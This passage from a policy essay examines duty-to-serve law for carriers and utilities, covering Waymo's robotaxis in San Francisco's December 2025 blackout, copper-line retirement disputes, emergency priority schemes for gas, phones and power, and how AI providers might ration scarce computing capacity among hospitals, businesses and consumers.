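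In May 2026, while reviewing Waymo's application to serve more of California, CPUC staff asked the company how it protects riders during operational disruptions. Waymo described its incident teams and how it communicates with riders, and the staff approved the expansion on 14 August. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) also records a protest from San Diego's transit agency, which cited the December blackout and feared that stalled cars would block its buses and trolleys. The staff dismissed the protest as outside the scope of their review, which covered only whether Waymo's passenger safety plan met existing requirements. The DMV is responsible for driving safety.

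Commissioner Matthew Baker's proposed decision of 4 September, CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), covers permits, airports and disclosure of where driverless cars may operate. It does not address the city's request for emergency plans, and it has no legal effect unless the commission adopts it. The proceeding remains open, so the commission could still consider that request.

So California's emergency rules for robotaxis aim mainly to keep them from getting in the way. The April rules do not require Waymo to carry anyone in a crisis, whatever duty a carrier has to accept passengers on an ordinary day. A company could comply by parking every car at the first sign of trouble. In December that would have been right, because the mayor was asking people to stay off the roads.

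### Could a city evacuate by robotaxi?

The answer would be different in a city that relied on robotaxis for evacuation, but San Francisco does not. In an emergency, SFMTA's operations centre supports evacuation, helps people who cannot leave by themselves and provides transport for city workers, including first responders. In its filing, the city mentions robotaxis in connection with evacuation only as a possible obstruction on the route.

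Some residents may still come to rely on robotaxis. Organisations for blind people were among those that supported Waymo's expansion, and many supporters cited better access for people with disabilities. Someone who cannot drive and has stopped using the bus loses their usual transport when the whole fleet stops running. Waymo's updated safety plan lets its staff arrange a replacement Waymo when a trip is interrupted, but this doesn't help when the whole fleet is out of service.

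The blackout also disrupted public transport on 20 December. BART, the regional railway, closed two downtown stations and cut back some lines, though all its services were running again by 11 pm, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco PG&E customers start seeing power restored after massive outage*. Muni trains could not enter the city's two subways because the outage had affected the train control computer, and the Market Street subway stayed shut through the evening.

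SFMTA's *Keeping San Francisco Moving in Challenging Times* describes how shuttle buses replaced trains between Castro and Embarcadero stations and how staff combined two train lines to preserve service in several neighbourhoods. Many Muni operators drove through blacked-out areas, with instructions to go carefully and report hazards. Stalled Waymos blocked Muni vehicles in seven of the city's 42 recorded incidents, delaying one vehicle by 41 minutes.

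The buses probably did better because each had a driver who could judge a dark junction without asking anyone, whereas the subway trains and many of the robotaxis depended on a central system. Public ownership is a weaker explanation, because the same public agency ran the trains, which stopped. A legal duty to keep running would not have given Waymo's cars the ability to judge junctions on their own. The blackout began at a regulated utility's substation, where a fire had reportedly caused a similar blackout in 2003.

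Capacity is also a problem. If all 829 Waymos had carried four passengers each, they would have moved about 3,300 people per trip, in a city of more than 800,000. Fifty-five buses carrying 60 people each could move as many and take up much less road.

The April rules do not provide what a city would need if it still wanted robotaxis in its evacuation plan. Depots would need backup power, because Waymo's facilities lost power in December. The cars would have to cross intersections with dark traffic lights when the phone network was down. The company would have to commit a number of cars in advance, and the city would have to decide who gets them.

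The rules for restricted zones would also need to change so that officials could let particular cars in. As the DMV describes the zones, no driverless car may enter one until the incident is over, so closing a burning neighbourhood to keep robotaxis out of firefighters' way would also stop them from collecting residents. Until a city has all of this in writing and has tested it in a drill, it should plan its evacuations around buses.

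## What does the duty to serve require of carriers and utilities?

The duty to serve anyone who asks on reasonable terms is several centuries old. It developed around inns, ferries and carts, and legislatures later wrote it into the laws that govern telephones and electricity. It requires less in an emergency than the name suggests, and companies receive considerable benefits in exchange.

### From inns to power lines

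English courts imposed the duty to serve on people who offered their trade to everyone. In Jackson v. Rogers (1683), the court held that a customer could sue a common carrier who had room for his goods and refused them. An innkeeper who turned away a traveller despite having an empty bed could also be sued. According to Ray's *Off the Rails*, the common law at first covered a wider group of "public callings" and later kept the special duties only for carriers and innkeepers. The judges' reason was that travellers far from home, and merchants who had handed over their goods, were easy to exploit.

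A different reason arose with businesses that needed the state's help to exist. A gas company had to dig up public streets, and a railway had to take private land for its track. Courts treated this as a bargain in which the company owed service to the whole public in return for such privileges. Ray argues that until the Fourteenth Amendment of 1868 the law recognised only these two grounds, offering to carry or lodge the public and using a government privilege. Railways met both because they also offered to carry the public.

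Telegraph companies owed the duty because they too needed the power to run their lines across other people's land. They also had to decide whose message went first. Under an 1846 rule, messages went in order of arrival, except for government messages in "great public emergencies". The exception favoured the state over the sender with the most urgent need, and left the ranking of everyone else to later priority schemes.

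The largest expansion came from the grain trade. Illinois capped the prices Chicago's grain warehouses could charge, and the Supreme Court upheld the cap in Munn v. Illinois (1877) because the warehouses were "affected with a public interest". Werbach's *Is Uber a Common Carrier?* traces modern utility regulation to that ruling and argues that Uber resembles a utility too. Ray thinks Munn led the law in the wrong direction. The Court applied the phrase to any property whose use interests the public, which could include nearly any business.

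State legislatures then wrote the duty into statutes. *Obligation to Serve in Every State* collects many of them. Alaska's is unusually direct about continuity, requiring a utility's service to be "reasonably continuous and without unreasonable interruption or delay". Florida's utilities must serve each person who applies, and Alabama's must keep reserves for "reasonable contingencies". Many other states require only adequate and efficient service.

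What counts as reasonable under this wording changes in an emergency. A power company that kept its lines in repair and sent crews out promptly after a storm has probably met Alaska's standard, even if some homes lost power for a week. A company that let its poles rot has probably violated it, however hard its crews worked afterwards. Compliance therefore depends mostly on what the company did before the storm.

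The remedies are slow as well. In Connecticut, a person can petition the regulator if a utility refuses them adequate service, and the regulator then has up to 60 days to issue an order or send the matter to a hearing. That process can get a house connected, but it is too slow to help someone whose power has just failed.

### What excuses a failure

Under the common law, carriers were liable for lost or damaged goods almost regardless of fault. Courts accepted a few excuses and developed similar ones for delays and refusals of service.

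An act of God is a natural event that no reasonable care could have guarded against. The Supreme Court excused a railway on this ground in Railroad Company v. Reeves (1869), after a flood at Chattanooga, Tennessee, soaked a load of tobacco on its cars in March 1867. In Read v. Spaulding (1864), New York's highest court rejected the same excuse and made a carrier pay for goods damaged by a flood in Albany, because they would have left the city before the flood if the carrier had not been late.

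Lack of capacity is an even older excuse. In White's Case (1558), an innkeeper told a traveller that the house was full, but the traveller stayed anyway and thieves robbed him. The judges did not hold the innkeeper responsible. Railways later had to own enough cars for normal business, including predictable busy seasons, but not for every surge.

A shortage excuses a company from serving everyone fully, but the company must still divide what it has fairly. In Pennsylvania Railroad v. Puritan Coal (1915), the railway did not have enough coal cars for all the mines on its line. The Supreme Court accepted that a carrier need not be ready for unexpected demand, but it upheld Puritan's award against the railway, which had given another mining company more than its fair share of the cars.

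Whether a strike excused a railway's delay depended on what the strikers did. In Blackstock v. New York and Erie Railroad (1859), engineers refused to work, and a load of potatoes arrived late. The railway had to pay because it was responsible for its employees' refusal. In Geismer v. Lake Shore Railway (1886), strikers used violence to stop trains that the company had other workers ready to run. The same court excused the delay because the company could not control the people blocking its line.

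Courts have been wary of companies that refuse service because they think it unsafe. Several railways argued in the 1970s that spent nuclear fuel was too dangerous to carry as ordinary freight. In Akron, Canton & Youngstown Railroad v. ICC (1979), a federal appeals court ruled that they had to carry it if the shipment met federal safety rules, and that they could not replace the regulators' judgement with their own. An AI provider that refuses a request as too dangerous is mostly applying its own rules, so a court would have no comparable public standard to hold it to.

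Power companies have more freedom to suspend service. In autumn 2019, PG&E cut electricity to large parts of northern California to keep its lines from starting wildfires in high winds. A customer sued, claiming the shutoffs were necessary only because the company had neglected its equipment. The California Supreme Court blocked the suit in Gantner v. PG&E (2023), holding that it would interfere with the state utilities commission's supervision of shutoffs. The court did not decide whether PG&E had been careless.

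In most of these cases, the excuse worked when the cause lay outside the company's control and the company had not made matters worse. In San Francisco's December 2025 blackout, Waymo did not cause the traffic lights to fail, but it did decide how many remote assistants to employ and how often its cars would ask them for help. A court that followed Read v. Spaulding would probably excuse Waymo for the failed lights but not for those decisions.

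### Ending a service

In the English case Payne v. Partridge (1690), the owner of a ferry had stopped running his boat and built a bridge in its place. The judges said he could not make the change without a licence, even though the bridge might have been more convenient. American telephone companies are now in much the same dispute over replacing their copper wires.

Under section 214 of the Communications Act, a telephone company may not discontinue, reduce or impair service to a community unless the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) finds that the change will not harm the "public convenience and necessity" and approves it. The FCC can also authorise a temporary stop in an emergency. The requirement covers service, not equipment. In a rule published in the Federal Register (2026), the FCC says it has no authority to stop a company from retiring its copper lines, but the company needs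 approval if customers will lose a service as a result.

The FCC made that approval easier to get in March 2026. Under its new order, every application takes effect automatically after 31 days unless the agency intervenes, according to tlp.law's *FCC Releases Adopted R&O Modernizing Networks and Services* (2026). Companies may also close an old voice service to new customers without applying. The FCC argues that carriers have been spending money on deteriorating networks that lose subscribers every year, when they could have spent it on modern ones. It also states in the order that federal law overrides conflicting state rules.

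California requires at least one telephone company in every area to be the carrier of last resort, which the California Public Utilities Commission defines as a company that "stands ready" to provide basic telephone service to any customer who requests it. AT&T has this role in much of the state. In 2023 it asked for the first time to give up the role, and in June 2024 the commission refused and began reviewing the rules.

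People in fire-prone areas had strong reasons to object, because a traditional landline draws its power from the telephone exchange and can work when the house has no electricity. Steve Hogle of Sonoma County told Jefferson Public Radio (2024) that without his copper line his household would not have known about an "extremely serious fire".

In February 2026, AT&T and the commission's own consumer advocates jointly proposed letting the company retire old lines in exchange for commitments to build fibre, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AT&T, Cal Advocates Reach Partial Deal on California Copper Retirement* (2026). On 20 May, AT&T also asked the FCC to declare that California's rules could not interfere with withdrawals the FCC had approved. On 29 June, the FCC cleared AT&T to end copper voice service at more than 184,000 locations, but the state's rules still prevented it from doing so.

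In *WLF Urges FCC to Preempt California's Carrier-of-Last-Resort Rules* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation, a campaign group that backs AT&T, argued for overriding the rules because they make it impossible for a company to comply with both the state and federal governments. It also complained that the state's review bars AT&T from applying again until 2028. In its comments to the FCC, the CPUC replied that its rules don't stop AT&T from retiring copper or building fibre, and that the company had just committed $19 billion to high-speed internet in California.

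The main disagreement is about what may replace a landline. California is less willing than the FCC to accept wireless coverage, according to *California Sues FCC Over Copper Preemption Order* (Neenan, 2026). Ryan Johnston, a lawyer at the consumer group The Utility Reform Network (TURN), agreed that AT&T's replacement service is adequate in some places. But he said that mountains and valleys block the signal elsewhere, and that some people's medical alert devices run directly on the old lines. His remarks appear in press reports collected by TURN.

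On 20 November 2026 the FCC sided with AT&T, over Commissioner Anna Gomez's dissent, and overrode the California rules that required the company to get state approval before withdrawing basic service. According to the reports TURN collected, AT&T may begin ending service to about 184,000 homes and 15,000 businesses in June 2027. California has sued. YubaNet's *RCRC, TURN and CWA Seek Court Review of FCC Decision* (2026) reported on 2 December that rural counties, TURN and a telephone workers' union had also asked a federal court to review the order. As of early December, AT&T has not yet withdrawn the service, and the courts may still stop it.

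The FCC has a point that keeping an old network running for a shrinking number of customers is expensive. But the rules it overrode do not require copper. A replacement that works in normal conditions may also fail during a fire, when people need it. A better rule would let AT&T retire a line once its replacement had worked at that address through a long power cut.

The US Constitution also limits a state's power to make a company keep providing a service. The Brooks-Scanlon company ran a lumber business in Louisiana and a small railway that lost money. The state ordered it to keep the railway running, and Louisiana's highest court thought this fair because the business as a whole might be profitable. In Brooks-Scanlon v. Railroad Commission (1920), the US Supreme Court disagreed. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the state could not force a carrier to run even a branch of its business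 at a loss, "much less the whole business of carriage". The company did not have to spend its lumber profits, or any other money, on keeping the railway open.

Companies have only limited protection against being made to run a service at a loss. In Broad River Power v. South Carolina (1930), a company wanted to abandon its unprofitable streetcars in Columbia and keep its profitable electricity business. The Supreme Court let the state refuse because the company held both under a single franchise, or public licence. Regulators have also long made railways and utilities run particular lines at a loss when the company's regulated business as a whole earned a fair return.

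A rule that made a provider keep serving through a two-week flood would probably be allowed under Brooks-Scanlon, especially if the provider could charge for the service. An order to maintain an unprofitable product for years would be much more vulnerable to challenge. Some statutes include a similar limit. For example, Louisiana's regulator may order an electric utility to extend its lines only where the new revenue will give a fair return.

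### What utilities get in return

In return for accepting these obligations, a utility usually gets a territory where no competitor may string a second set of wires, and often the power to run its own lines over private land. The territory also limits the duty. In Connecticut, people can demand adequate service only from a company whose charter covers the place where they live.

The company also gets prices that cover its costs. Regulators generally start from a formula:

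*Revenue allowed = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (rate of return × capital invested)*

Suppose a small power company has $500 million invested, a permitted return of 9%, and $150 million a year in operating costs, depreciation and taxes. It may collect $195 million a year, which is an average of 13 cents per kilowatt-hour if it sells 1.5 billion. If a storm then does $15 million of damage and the regulator lets the company recover that cost over one year, the price rises to 14 cents. Customers pay for the repairs and for the spare equipment and crews that the company keeps ready for the next storm.

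The formula gives the utility a chance to earn the return, not a guarantee, and regulators can refuse to pass wasteful spending on to customers. Rate-setting is also political. The TURN collection includes a report that California's commission voted to let PG&E collect another $456 million from its customers starting in January 2027, days before a governor who had promised to freeze rates takes office. A long enough freeze would leave the utility still bound by its duties but without the income to pay for them.

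Limited liability, the least familiar part of the bargain, protected telegraph companies early on. In Primrose v. Western Union (1894), an error in a coded message led a wool dealer's agent to buy wool the dealer had not ordered, at a loss of more than $20,000. The Supreme Court held the dealer to the company's terms, which limited its liability to the price of the message, a little over a dollar, unless he paid extra to have it repeated back. Electricity and telephone companies later wrote similar limits into their tariffs, the public schedules of prices and terms that regulators approve.

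A lawsuit over New York's blackout of July 1977 tested the limits of this protection. Failures on the system of Consolidated Edison, the city's electricity company, had cut power to most of the city for about a day. A grocery chain that was a customer of the company sued over spoiled food and lost sales. A jury found the company grossly negligent, meaning that its carelessness went far beyond an ordinary mistake, and New York's highest court upheld the chain's award in 1981.

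Julius Strauss, 77, lived in a Queens apartment building where an electric pump supplied the water, so the blackout left his taps dry. On the second day he went to the basement for water, fell on the dark stairs and was injured. Strauss paid Consolidated Edison for the electricity in his own apartment, but his landlord, Belle Realty, had the contract for the stairs and other common areas.

In Strauss v. Belle Realty (1985), the same court ruled that he could not sue Consolidated Edison because he was not its customer for the electricity on those stairs. Millions of people had lost power, and the judges feared that if they allowed his claim, they could find no sensible limit on who else could sue. They restricted liability to the company's contract customers, even though they accepted that it had been grossly negligent. Judge Bernard Meyer dissented, objecting that the company had offered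 no proof that such claims would ruin it and that the majority had simply assumed they would.

Meyer had the better argument about evidence. A court could have asked for the company's accounts and insurance details, and capped its total liability if necessary. But the majority had reason to worry, because one failure can injure people across a whole city, and everyone eventually pays for it through their bills.

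The New York court had been just as protective of a water company in Moch v. Rensselaer Water (1928). The company failed to keep enough pressure at the city's hydrants, and a warehouse burned down. The warehouse's owner could not recover damages because the company had made its promise to the city. A hospital patient harmed by an AI outage would be in a similar position, since the provider's customer is the hospital, not the patient.

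Cherry (2008), in *Maintaining Critical Rules to Enable Sustainable Communications Infrastructures*, warns against removing parts of this bargain one at a time. When deregulation ended telephone tariffs, it also removed the caps on what companies might owe after a catastrophic failure. Cherry argues that this could weaken the networks, because investors may not fund a system if a single failure could bankrupt its owner. Nuclear power plants have special liability rules for much the same reason. Her argument is about incentives and does not show that any network became less reliable. It is still a reason not to give a company a strict continuity duty and unlimited liability while leaving it to find the money on its own.

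### Is there one law of common carriage?

The cases so far come from inns, railways, telegraphs and power companies, and they do not all follow the same rules. Reid (2024), in *Uncommon Carriage*, concludes that there is no general law of common carriage. He argues that judges and legislators use the phrase to make a policy sound traditional and so avoid arguing for it on its merits.

Reid separates three questions that the term "common carrier" combines: which companies count as carriers, what rules apply to them, and whether those rules respect the constitutional protection of free speech. The answers to each in American law have varied across broadcasting, cable television, telephones and internet access, depending on the technology and politics of the time. Calling a company a common carrier therefore does not determine what it must do. Reid was writing about state laws that stop social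 media companies from removing users' posts. Texas and Florida had defended their laws partly by calling the companies common carriers.

Ray accepts that the law is confused but thinks it has a workable core. Under his test, a business owes the duty if it offers to carry people or goods for the public or to lodge travellers, or if it uses a privilege that only the state can grant. The test covers internet access providers, because they use public rights of way, but not social media companies. He would drop the idea that market power alone makes a company a carrier. Cherry also finds a core in the old common law. She thinks much of the confusion arose because people mistook the twentieth-century statutes for the original rules.

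Reid's argument is strongest on communications and speech, the field from which he draws his examples. The law of electricity and gas looks much more consistent. Colorado, Idaho and Illinois use almost the same words to require service that promotes the "safety, health, comfort, and convenience" of customers and the public. But these duties come from statutes, so their consistency does not show that courts could derive the same duties for a new industry from the common law alone.

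Ray's own theory also supports part of Reid's point, because his two kinds of carrier have different duties. A railway had to pay for nearly any damage to the goods in its care, while a telegraph company had to accept everyone's messages but did not have to guarantee them. Neither label determines how much spare capacity a company must hold for a disaster or how much notice it must give before it withdraws. Under Ray's test, a robotaxi company is a carrier because it moves people, but a company that only answers requests to an AI model is not, unless it also depends on a privilege from the state.

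## Who is served first when there is not enough capacity?

The railway in the Puritan Coal case had to share its coal cars among mines that had similar claims to them. Electricity, gas and telephone companies have customers with very different needs, so regulators have helped draw up lists of who keeps service longest. AI providers also ration when demand exceeds capacity, but mostly by price.

### Rotating power cuts

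Electricity supply has to match demand at every moment, or the grid can collapse. When too many power stations fail, the grid operator orders local utilities to disconnect some customers and gives each utility a share of the cut. Each utility switches off a group of circuits, each of which might feed a few streets, for perhaps 15 to 30 minutes. It then restores them and switches off the next group.

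When a utility orders blackouts during a shortage, it spares circuits that feed critical customers, such as hospitals and police stations. It also holds back other circuits as a last defence, to be disconnected automatically if the grid is close to collapse. In Texas, these reserved circuits must cover at least a quarter of demand, according to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a report by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and NERC, which sets reliability standards for the American grid.

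Every exemption lengthens the cuts for everyone else. Suppose a utility holds back 25% of its demand for automatic disconnection and exempts another 15% as critical, so it can rotate cuts only among the circuits that carry the remaining 60%. Each of those circuits is off for one hour in six if the utility has to shed 10% of demand, and half the time if it has to shed 30%.

### Nine tiers of gas customer

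Rotating outages work poorly for gas because someone may have to visit each home after an interruption to relight the appliances safely. When the United States ran short of natural gas in the early 1970s, regulators ranked customers by priority instead.

The Federal Power Commission, FERC's predecessor, regulated the interstate pipelines. It chose a quick legal route that gave it no power to impose its own rationing plans, so it pressed pipelines to file plans that followed its guidelines, as the court in *Hercules Incorporated v. Federal Power Commission* described. In 1973 it published nine categories, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Utilization and conservation of natural resources* still listed in August 2026. In simplified form, they run from the last customers to lose gas to the first:

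- **Category 1:** homes and small businesses.
- **Category 2:** large commercial customers, and factories with firm contracts that need gas to protect the plant, as a raw material, or for work that other fuels cannot do.
- **Category 3:** most other industrial uses.
- **Categories 4 and 5:** factories with firm contracts that burn gas in boilers and could burn something else, with the largest users lower.
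- **Categories 6 to 9:** customers with cheaper, interruptible contracts who could use another fuel, again with the largest users lowest.

A pipeline had to cut off a lower-priority category completely before reducing deliveries to the one above. Pipelines were also supposed to keep enough flexibility to make emergency deliveries to prevent irreparable injury to life or property.

Under the 1973 rule, a customer counted as able to use another fuel even if it had never installed the equipment. Otherwise, a factory could have gained higher priority by not buying an oil burner.

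The ranking also applied to gas resold by middlemen. Pipelines sold much of their gas to local distributors, so they had to get a breakdown of its final uses from these wholesale customers, as Chief Judge Coffin explained in a 1978 ruling. An AI provider would need similar information from the companies that build on its models. It may know that a software firm sends a million requests a day without knowing that some of them come from emergency call centres.

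The rule counted institutions as commercial customers, so a large hospital would have ranked in category 2, below a corner shop. Texas's own rationing order, *Curtailment Plan*, put hospitals and schools in the top group with homes.

FERC's *Implementation of the Executive Order Entitled Zero-Based Budgeting to Unleash American Energy* (2025) set the federal list to expire on 5 December 2026 unless the commission extends it after public comment. That deadline was still in the code in mid-August.

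### Telephone calls that go first

Telephone networks jam in disasters because too many people call at once. In the United States, CISA manages three schemes that help emergency staff get through.

The Government Emergency Telecommunications Service (GETS) covers calls on the landline network. CISA's *Government Emergency Telecommunications Service* (2023) says it is open to governments at every level, and to companies and charities with essential safety or security work. A call gains priority in four steps:

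1. Before any emergency, the organisation enrols its staff, and each person gets a card with an access number and a PIN.
2. In the emergency, the caller dials the access number, then enters the PIN and the number they want.
3. The network checks the PIN and marks the call as a priority. If the checking system has failed, the call goes through anyway.
4. If no line is free, the call can wait up to 30 seconds for one, or take a route through another long-distance company.

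CISA designed the service to complete 90% of its calls when traffic reaches eight times the network's normal capacity, and says it has consistently met that standard in real emergencies. The service still needs a working phone line, because priority does not help when the network is down.

Mobile phones have a separate scheme, the Wireless Priority Service, which authorised users invoke by dialling star-272 before the number they want. The FCC's *Wireless Priority Service (WPS) for National Security and Emergency Preparedness (NSEP)* sets five priority levels. Level 1 covers the president, governors, mayors and a limited number of technicians essential to repairing the wireless networks. Level 2 covers disaster response managers, and level 3 covers police, fire crews, paramedics and hospital staff. Utilities and transport are at level 4, and recovery work such as running shelters is at level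 5.

Putting politicians ahead of paramedics looks self-serving. The FCC reasons that the priority levels suit the first 24 to 72 hours, when somebody has to direct the response, but I expect paramedics to have the more urgent call more often than this order allows.

The rule also requires carriers to always keep a reasonable amount of capacity for ordinary users, and a priority call may never displace a 911 call. The FCC lets carriers cut off other calls in progress to make room for priority calls, and T-Mobile's *Wireless Priority Service (WPS)* offers this to registered agencies. CISA, however, told users in 2023 that priority calls do not do this.

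Telecommunications Service Priority sets the order in which phone companies repair and install lines. An organisation has to register a line before the line fails, and CISA can take up to 30 days to issue the code that the phone company needs. The scheme covered about 365,000 lines when the FCC revised its rules in 2022, and the rules now include internet-based voice, data and video. A hospital could therefore get its internet connection repaired early, but the scheme gives it no priority with its AI provider.

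Carriers must take part in the repair scheme, while the mobile scheme is voluntary and GETS runs on government contracts. The FCC's *Review of Rules and Requirements For Priority Services* (2022) explains that the repair and mobile rules also protect the carriers. Without them, a phone company that put a hospital first might have broken the law against unreasonable preference between customers. A legislature that required AI providers to treat customers equally would need to include the same protection.

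### Texas, February 2021

On 15 February 2021, extreme cold was shutting down power stations across Texas. At 1:20 am the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, ordered utilities to cut 1,000 megawatts of demand. More stations failed, and at one point operators had nine minutes to prevent a collapse that could have blacked out the whole grid. By 7 pm the cuts had reached 20,000 megawatts, more than a quarter of the grid's record winter demand.

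Utilities could not rotate cuts on that scale. After they exempted critical circuits and reserved others for automatic disconnection, they had too few left to rotate. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died, mostly from causes linked to the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning.

Some of the cuts made the shortage worse. Oncor, a utility whose territory includes the state's largest gas field, had 35 gas facilities on its list of customers to protect. It cut off dozens of others that needed electricity to supply gas, some of which fuelled power stations. The Texas Tribune's *Paperwork failures worsened Texas blackouts* (2021) explains that gas companies had to apply for protection on a form, and several large ones told legislators they had never heard of it. Others assumed they did not qualify. Some sites became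 critical only during the storm, when other sites froze.

During the storm, officials told companies to fill in the form. *Texas grapples with gas, grid failure behind winter blackout* reports that Oncor added 168 facilities that week and that its final count was 795. Each time a utility restored a site, it had to cut the same amount of power elsewhere. Eventually Oncor's chief operating officer told his boss, "I'm just going to turn on the Permian and see what happens," and restored power to the whole gas field.

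The effect of the missing forms is still uncertain. Christi Craddick, who chaired the state's gas regulator, told legislators that the power cuts had caused a domino effect and that gas equipment would not have frozen without them. FERC and NERC give this explanation less weight. Across Texas and its neighbours, freezing equipment at power stations caused 44% of the generating failures, and gas supply problems caused 27%. Gas production had also begun to fall the week before the cuts. Nobody knows how many gas sites lost power because of the cuts, since nobody had identified all the sites. A complete list would probably have shortened the blackouts without preventing them.

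The gas industry's priorities worked against the electricity industry's. Homes came first for gas, and power stations were much lower. Just before the storm, an advisory council recommended moving power stations up to second. Most gas furnaces need electricity to run, so a home with gas could still lose heat in a power cut.

Texas has since told its regulators to identify the gas sites that power stations depend on. Under the 2021 law, a site can count as critical only if it is prepared to operate in severe weather. The more sites a utility protects, the less demand it can cut during a shortage, so a group of the state's power utilities, the Joint TDUs, asked for several tiers of critical site instead of one broad class.

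AI could have a similar loop. A data centre needs electricity, and a power company might use an AI model to plan its repairs after a storm. If the provider cut off the power company to save capacity, it could delay the return of its own electricity. A provider's engineers may also use its models to fix the fault that caused the shortage. Reserving a few places at the very front for repair staff, as the phone scheme does, would suit AI as well.

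### How AI providers ration now

The most common way to ration capacity is a rate limit, which caps how much a customer can send in a minute so that one heavy user doesn't crowd out the rest. Providers can also move users to a smaller model that needs less computing power. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, for example, it switched free ChatGPT users to a smaller version once they reached their limit.

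OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* offers faster processing at a higher price per token, but this is a weak guarantee in a crisis. According to OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ*, OpenAI may move some of a customer's requests to standard processing, at the standard price, if the service is already slow and the customer's traffic is rising too quickly. Microsoft's *Priority processing* has a similar limit for customers whose traffic jumps by more than 50% in a short time.

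A hospital that normally sends 60 units of work might need to send 100 after a flood. That two-thirds increase could cause some of its requests to lose the priority it has paid for. The Government Emergency Telecommunications Service (GETS) instead exempts its calls from the controls that phone companies use to limit traffic when networks are congested.

Reserved capacity is a stronger protection. OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers* lets large customers buy a fixed amount of capacity in advance, which OpenAI says is available "even during periods of peak demand". A hospital preparing for a disaster this way would have to pay all year for capacity it might need for one week.

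No major AI provider appears to have published a promise to put hospitals or emergency services first. A customer could negotiate priority privately, and the US government might be able to require it through the Defense Production Act. Otherwise, priority depends on what service each customer has bought.

### Sharing 600 units among 1,100

Suppose a provider can normally supply 1,000 units of computing power, and a flooded data centre leaves it with 600. The same flood has raised demand to 1,100 units. The provider could share the 600 in at least three ways:

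| Customers | Demand | Equal shares | Paid reservations | Priority tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency services and hospitals | 100 | 55 | 44 | 100 |
| Power and telecoms | 150 | 82 | 67 | 150 |
| Business | 450 | 245 | 311 | 185 |
| Consumers | 400 | 218 | 178 | 165 |

Under equal shares, everyone gets about 55% of what they ask for, so a hospital loses nearly half its service, just as a games studio does.

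The third column shows a case where businesses have reserved 200 units, nobody else has reserved any, and the provider honours the reservations in full. The other 400 units must cover 900 units of demand, so everyone without a reservation gets 44% of their demand. Hospitals do worse than they would under equal shares.

Under tiers, the provider serves the first two groups in full, which takes 250 units. The remaining 350 units cover about 41% of what businesses and consumers want. Compared with equal shares, businesses lose 60 units and consumers lose 53. That seems reasonable to keep hospitals, power and telephones fully supplied, but it depends on customers being in the right groups.

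### False claims

Any business would like to be in the first group. Suppose a fifth of business demand, 90 units, gets in by describing itself as critical. The provider then has 260 units left for everyone else, enough to meet 34% of their demand instead of 41%. Consumers' share falls from 165 units to 137. If false claims reach 350 units, ordinary users get nothing, and beyond that hospitals start to lose service too.

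The telephone schemes limit this by having the government decide who qualifies. Phone companies also generally charge a monthly fee for each line with repair priority, which discourages customers from registering every line. AI providers would be poorly placed to decide who qualifies, since they would be turning down their own paying customers. It would be better for a regulator to issue codes, as CISA does for phone lines. An application builder could then attach a hospital's code to the hospital's requests, so that the provider prioritizes those requests but not those of the builder's other customers.

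Texas had the opposite problem, with too few claims. Regulators already know which hospitals and emergency call centres exist, so they could enrol them automatically and require forms only for less obvious cases.

### Users who can manage without

Some critical customers have a fallback. If power and telecoms companies could do half their AI work by other means, they would free 75 units of capacity, and businesses and consumers would get 50% of their demand instead of 41%.

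But a rule that cuts off customers with a fallback gives everyone a reason not to have one. The 1973 gas rule dealt with this by counting fallbacks a customer could have installed. FERC went further for farms in *Natural Gas Curtailment* (1980), deciding for itself which fuels were practical substitutes. A regulator could likewise decide which substitutes for an AI tool are adequate, and apply a stricter test during disasters than on normal days.

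The gas test is too harsh for hospitals, however. A factory that never bought an oil burner loses production, but a hospital that never practised without its AI tools endangers patients who had no say. The regulator should check the hospital's fallback every year and fine the hospital if it has none. During the flood, the provider should serve the hospital even if it has no fallback.

### People asking for help

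The consumers at the bottom of the list include people in the flood. Some will ask a chatbot how to treat a wound or turn off the gas, perhaps because they cannot get through to 911. If these requests make up 40 of the 400 consumer units, only about 16 of the 40 get an answer under tiers.

Serving all 40 first would reduce everyone else's share only from 41% to 38%, but identifying them is hard. A phone network recognises an emergency call by the number dialled, whereas a chatbot receives questions about floods and homework in the same way. Software could sort the questions, but it would make mistakes, and people would soon learn to describe ordinary questions as urgent.

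A minimum allowance would avoid the sorting. The provider could give everyone a few short answers an hour before giving more to anyone outside the priority groups. In *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025), Crowcroft and other computer scientists propose a permanent legal right of access, which is far more than a flood requires. They expect energy and network shortages to make companies restrict access through prices and subscriptions, and they point out that the EU's AI Act gives citizens no right to use AI services.

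Providers could serve more people by sending some requests to a smaller model. If the small model needs a quarter of the full model's computing power, the provider could use its remaining 350 units to answer every business and consumer request, with about 22% going to the full model and the rest to the small one. Electricity companies cannot do this, because a home cannot run on a lower grade of power. The small model's answers would be worse, which matters most for medical questions, so the provider should test the small model on those questions before a disaster.

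## What do critical infrastructure laws already require?

Most critical infrastructure laws require a company to prepare for disruption, report it and recover from it. They do little to stop an AI provider that runs short of capacity from putting its best-paying customers first, so a provider could do everything they require well and still leave a particular hospital without service during a flood. Telephone law is much stricter, though mainly about emergency calls.

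### Europe's general rules

The European Union passed two general laws in 2022. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive deals with threats such as floods, accidents and sabotage, and NIS2 deals with the security of networks and computer systems.

Under the resilience directive, national governments had until 17 July 2026 to name the critical organisations in 11 sectors, including energy, transport, health and drinking water. Within nine months of being named, an organisation must assess its risks. After ten months, it must have protective measures in place, including plans to find other suppliers to resume its service, and must report serious disruptions within 24 hours. For the organisations named last, these duties start around the middle of 2027.

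Digital infrastructure is one of the 11 sectors, but the directive exempts companies in that sector from these duties because NIS2 already covers them. A government could therefore name a cloud company as critical without giving it any new duties.

NIS2 requires companies to keep backups, plan for disaster recovery and check the security of their suppliers. They must warn the authorities of a significant incident within 24 hours, send a fuller report within 72 hours and, where appropriate, tell their customers. Jabbour argues that planners should assume several data centres in one region can fail together, as happened in the Gulf. Under NIS2, whether a company plans for this depends largely on its own risk assessment.

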